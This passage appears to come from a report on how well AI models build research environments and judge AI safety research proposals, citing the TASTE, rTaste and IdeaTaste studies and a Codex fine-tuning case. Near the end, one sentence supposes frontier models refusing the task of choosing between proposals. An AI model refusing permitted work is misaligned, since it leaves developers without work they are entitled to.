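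Training in this environment raised a small model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%, but the prompt specified supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct answers, rather than reinforcement learning. People had chosen the skill, the environment to copy, the model, the training method and a five-hour limit. They also asked to see sample images and had given Codex written instructions for running experiments and keeping records. The case shows that an agent can build a simple environment and run the training, but Codex decided very little about what was worth studying.

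Models are much less reliable at that kind of decision. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed them in pairs and scored them again. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong views and gave clearly different scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, did so 60% of the time, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing.

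With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Almost all the models scored too close to chance to rule out guessing, although Opus 5 and Sol were among the leaders on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The task is hard for people too, as researchers agreed with each other only about 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering.

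Models are better at coming up with research ideas than at choosing between them. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six frontier models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven papers. Model auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, and judged that 73 of those were also not obvious and went beyond the original paper. Choosing by the models' own rankings was not clearly better than taking the first experiment they had written. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), expert reviewers rated proposals without knowing which came from models. The models' proposals fell furthest behind human papers in their expected chance of success. A builder can therefore get plenty of candidate research tasks from models, but may need to run the experiments or consult experts to find the good ones.

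### Whether the need is greater

Much of what holds for software probably also holds for research with a measurable result. The builder can start from a known answer, a program can compute the score, and a weaker model can do much of the setup. The main difference is the compute required, because finding out how hard a task is, or whether a repaired grader still accepts good work, can take thousands of GPU-hours.

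Experts do seem more necessary where the result is a matter of judgement. A builder can't run a test to check whether a rubric rewards the right things, so making many rubrics and filtering them won't make up for a poor writer as well as it does in software. One expert may not be enough, because researchers often disagree before they have talked to each other.

The evidence doesn't show a greater need for frontier models here. They are so poor at choosing between research proposals that a developer would lose little if they refused that task. They may be more valuable as judges, because someone has to examine an agent's code and records after every attempt. Nobody seems to have tested this by replacing a frontier judge with a weaker one under the same grading procedure. The expert opinions for such a test would be affordable. Falck and colleagues paid their researchers £150 per task, and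 at that rate 117 rankings cost about £17,550 before bonuses.
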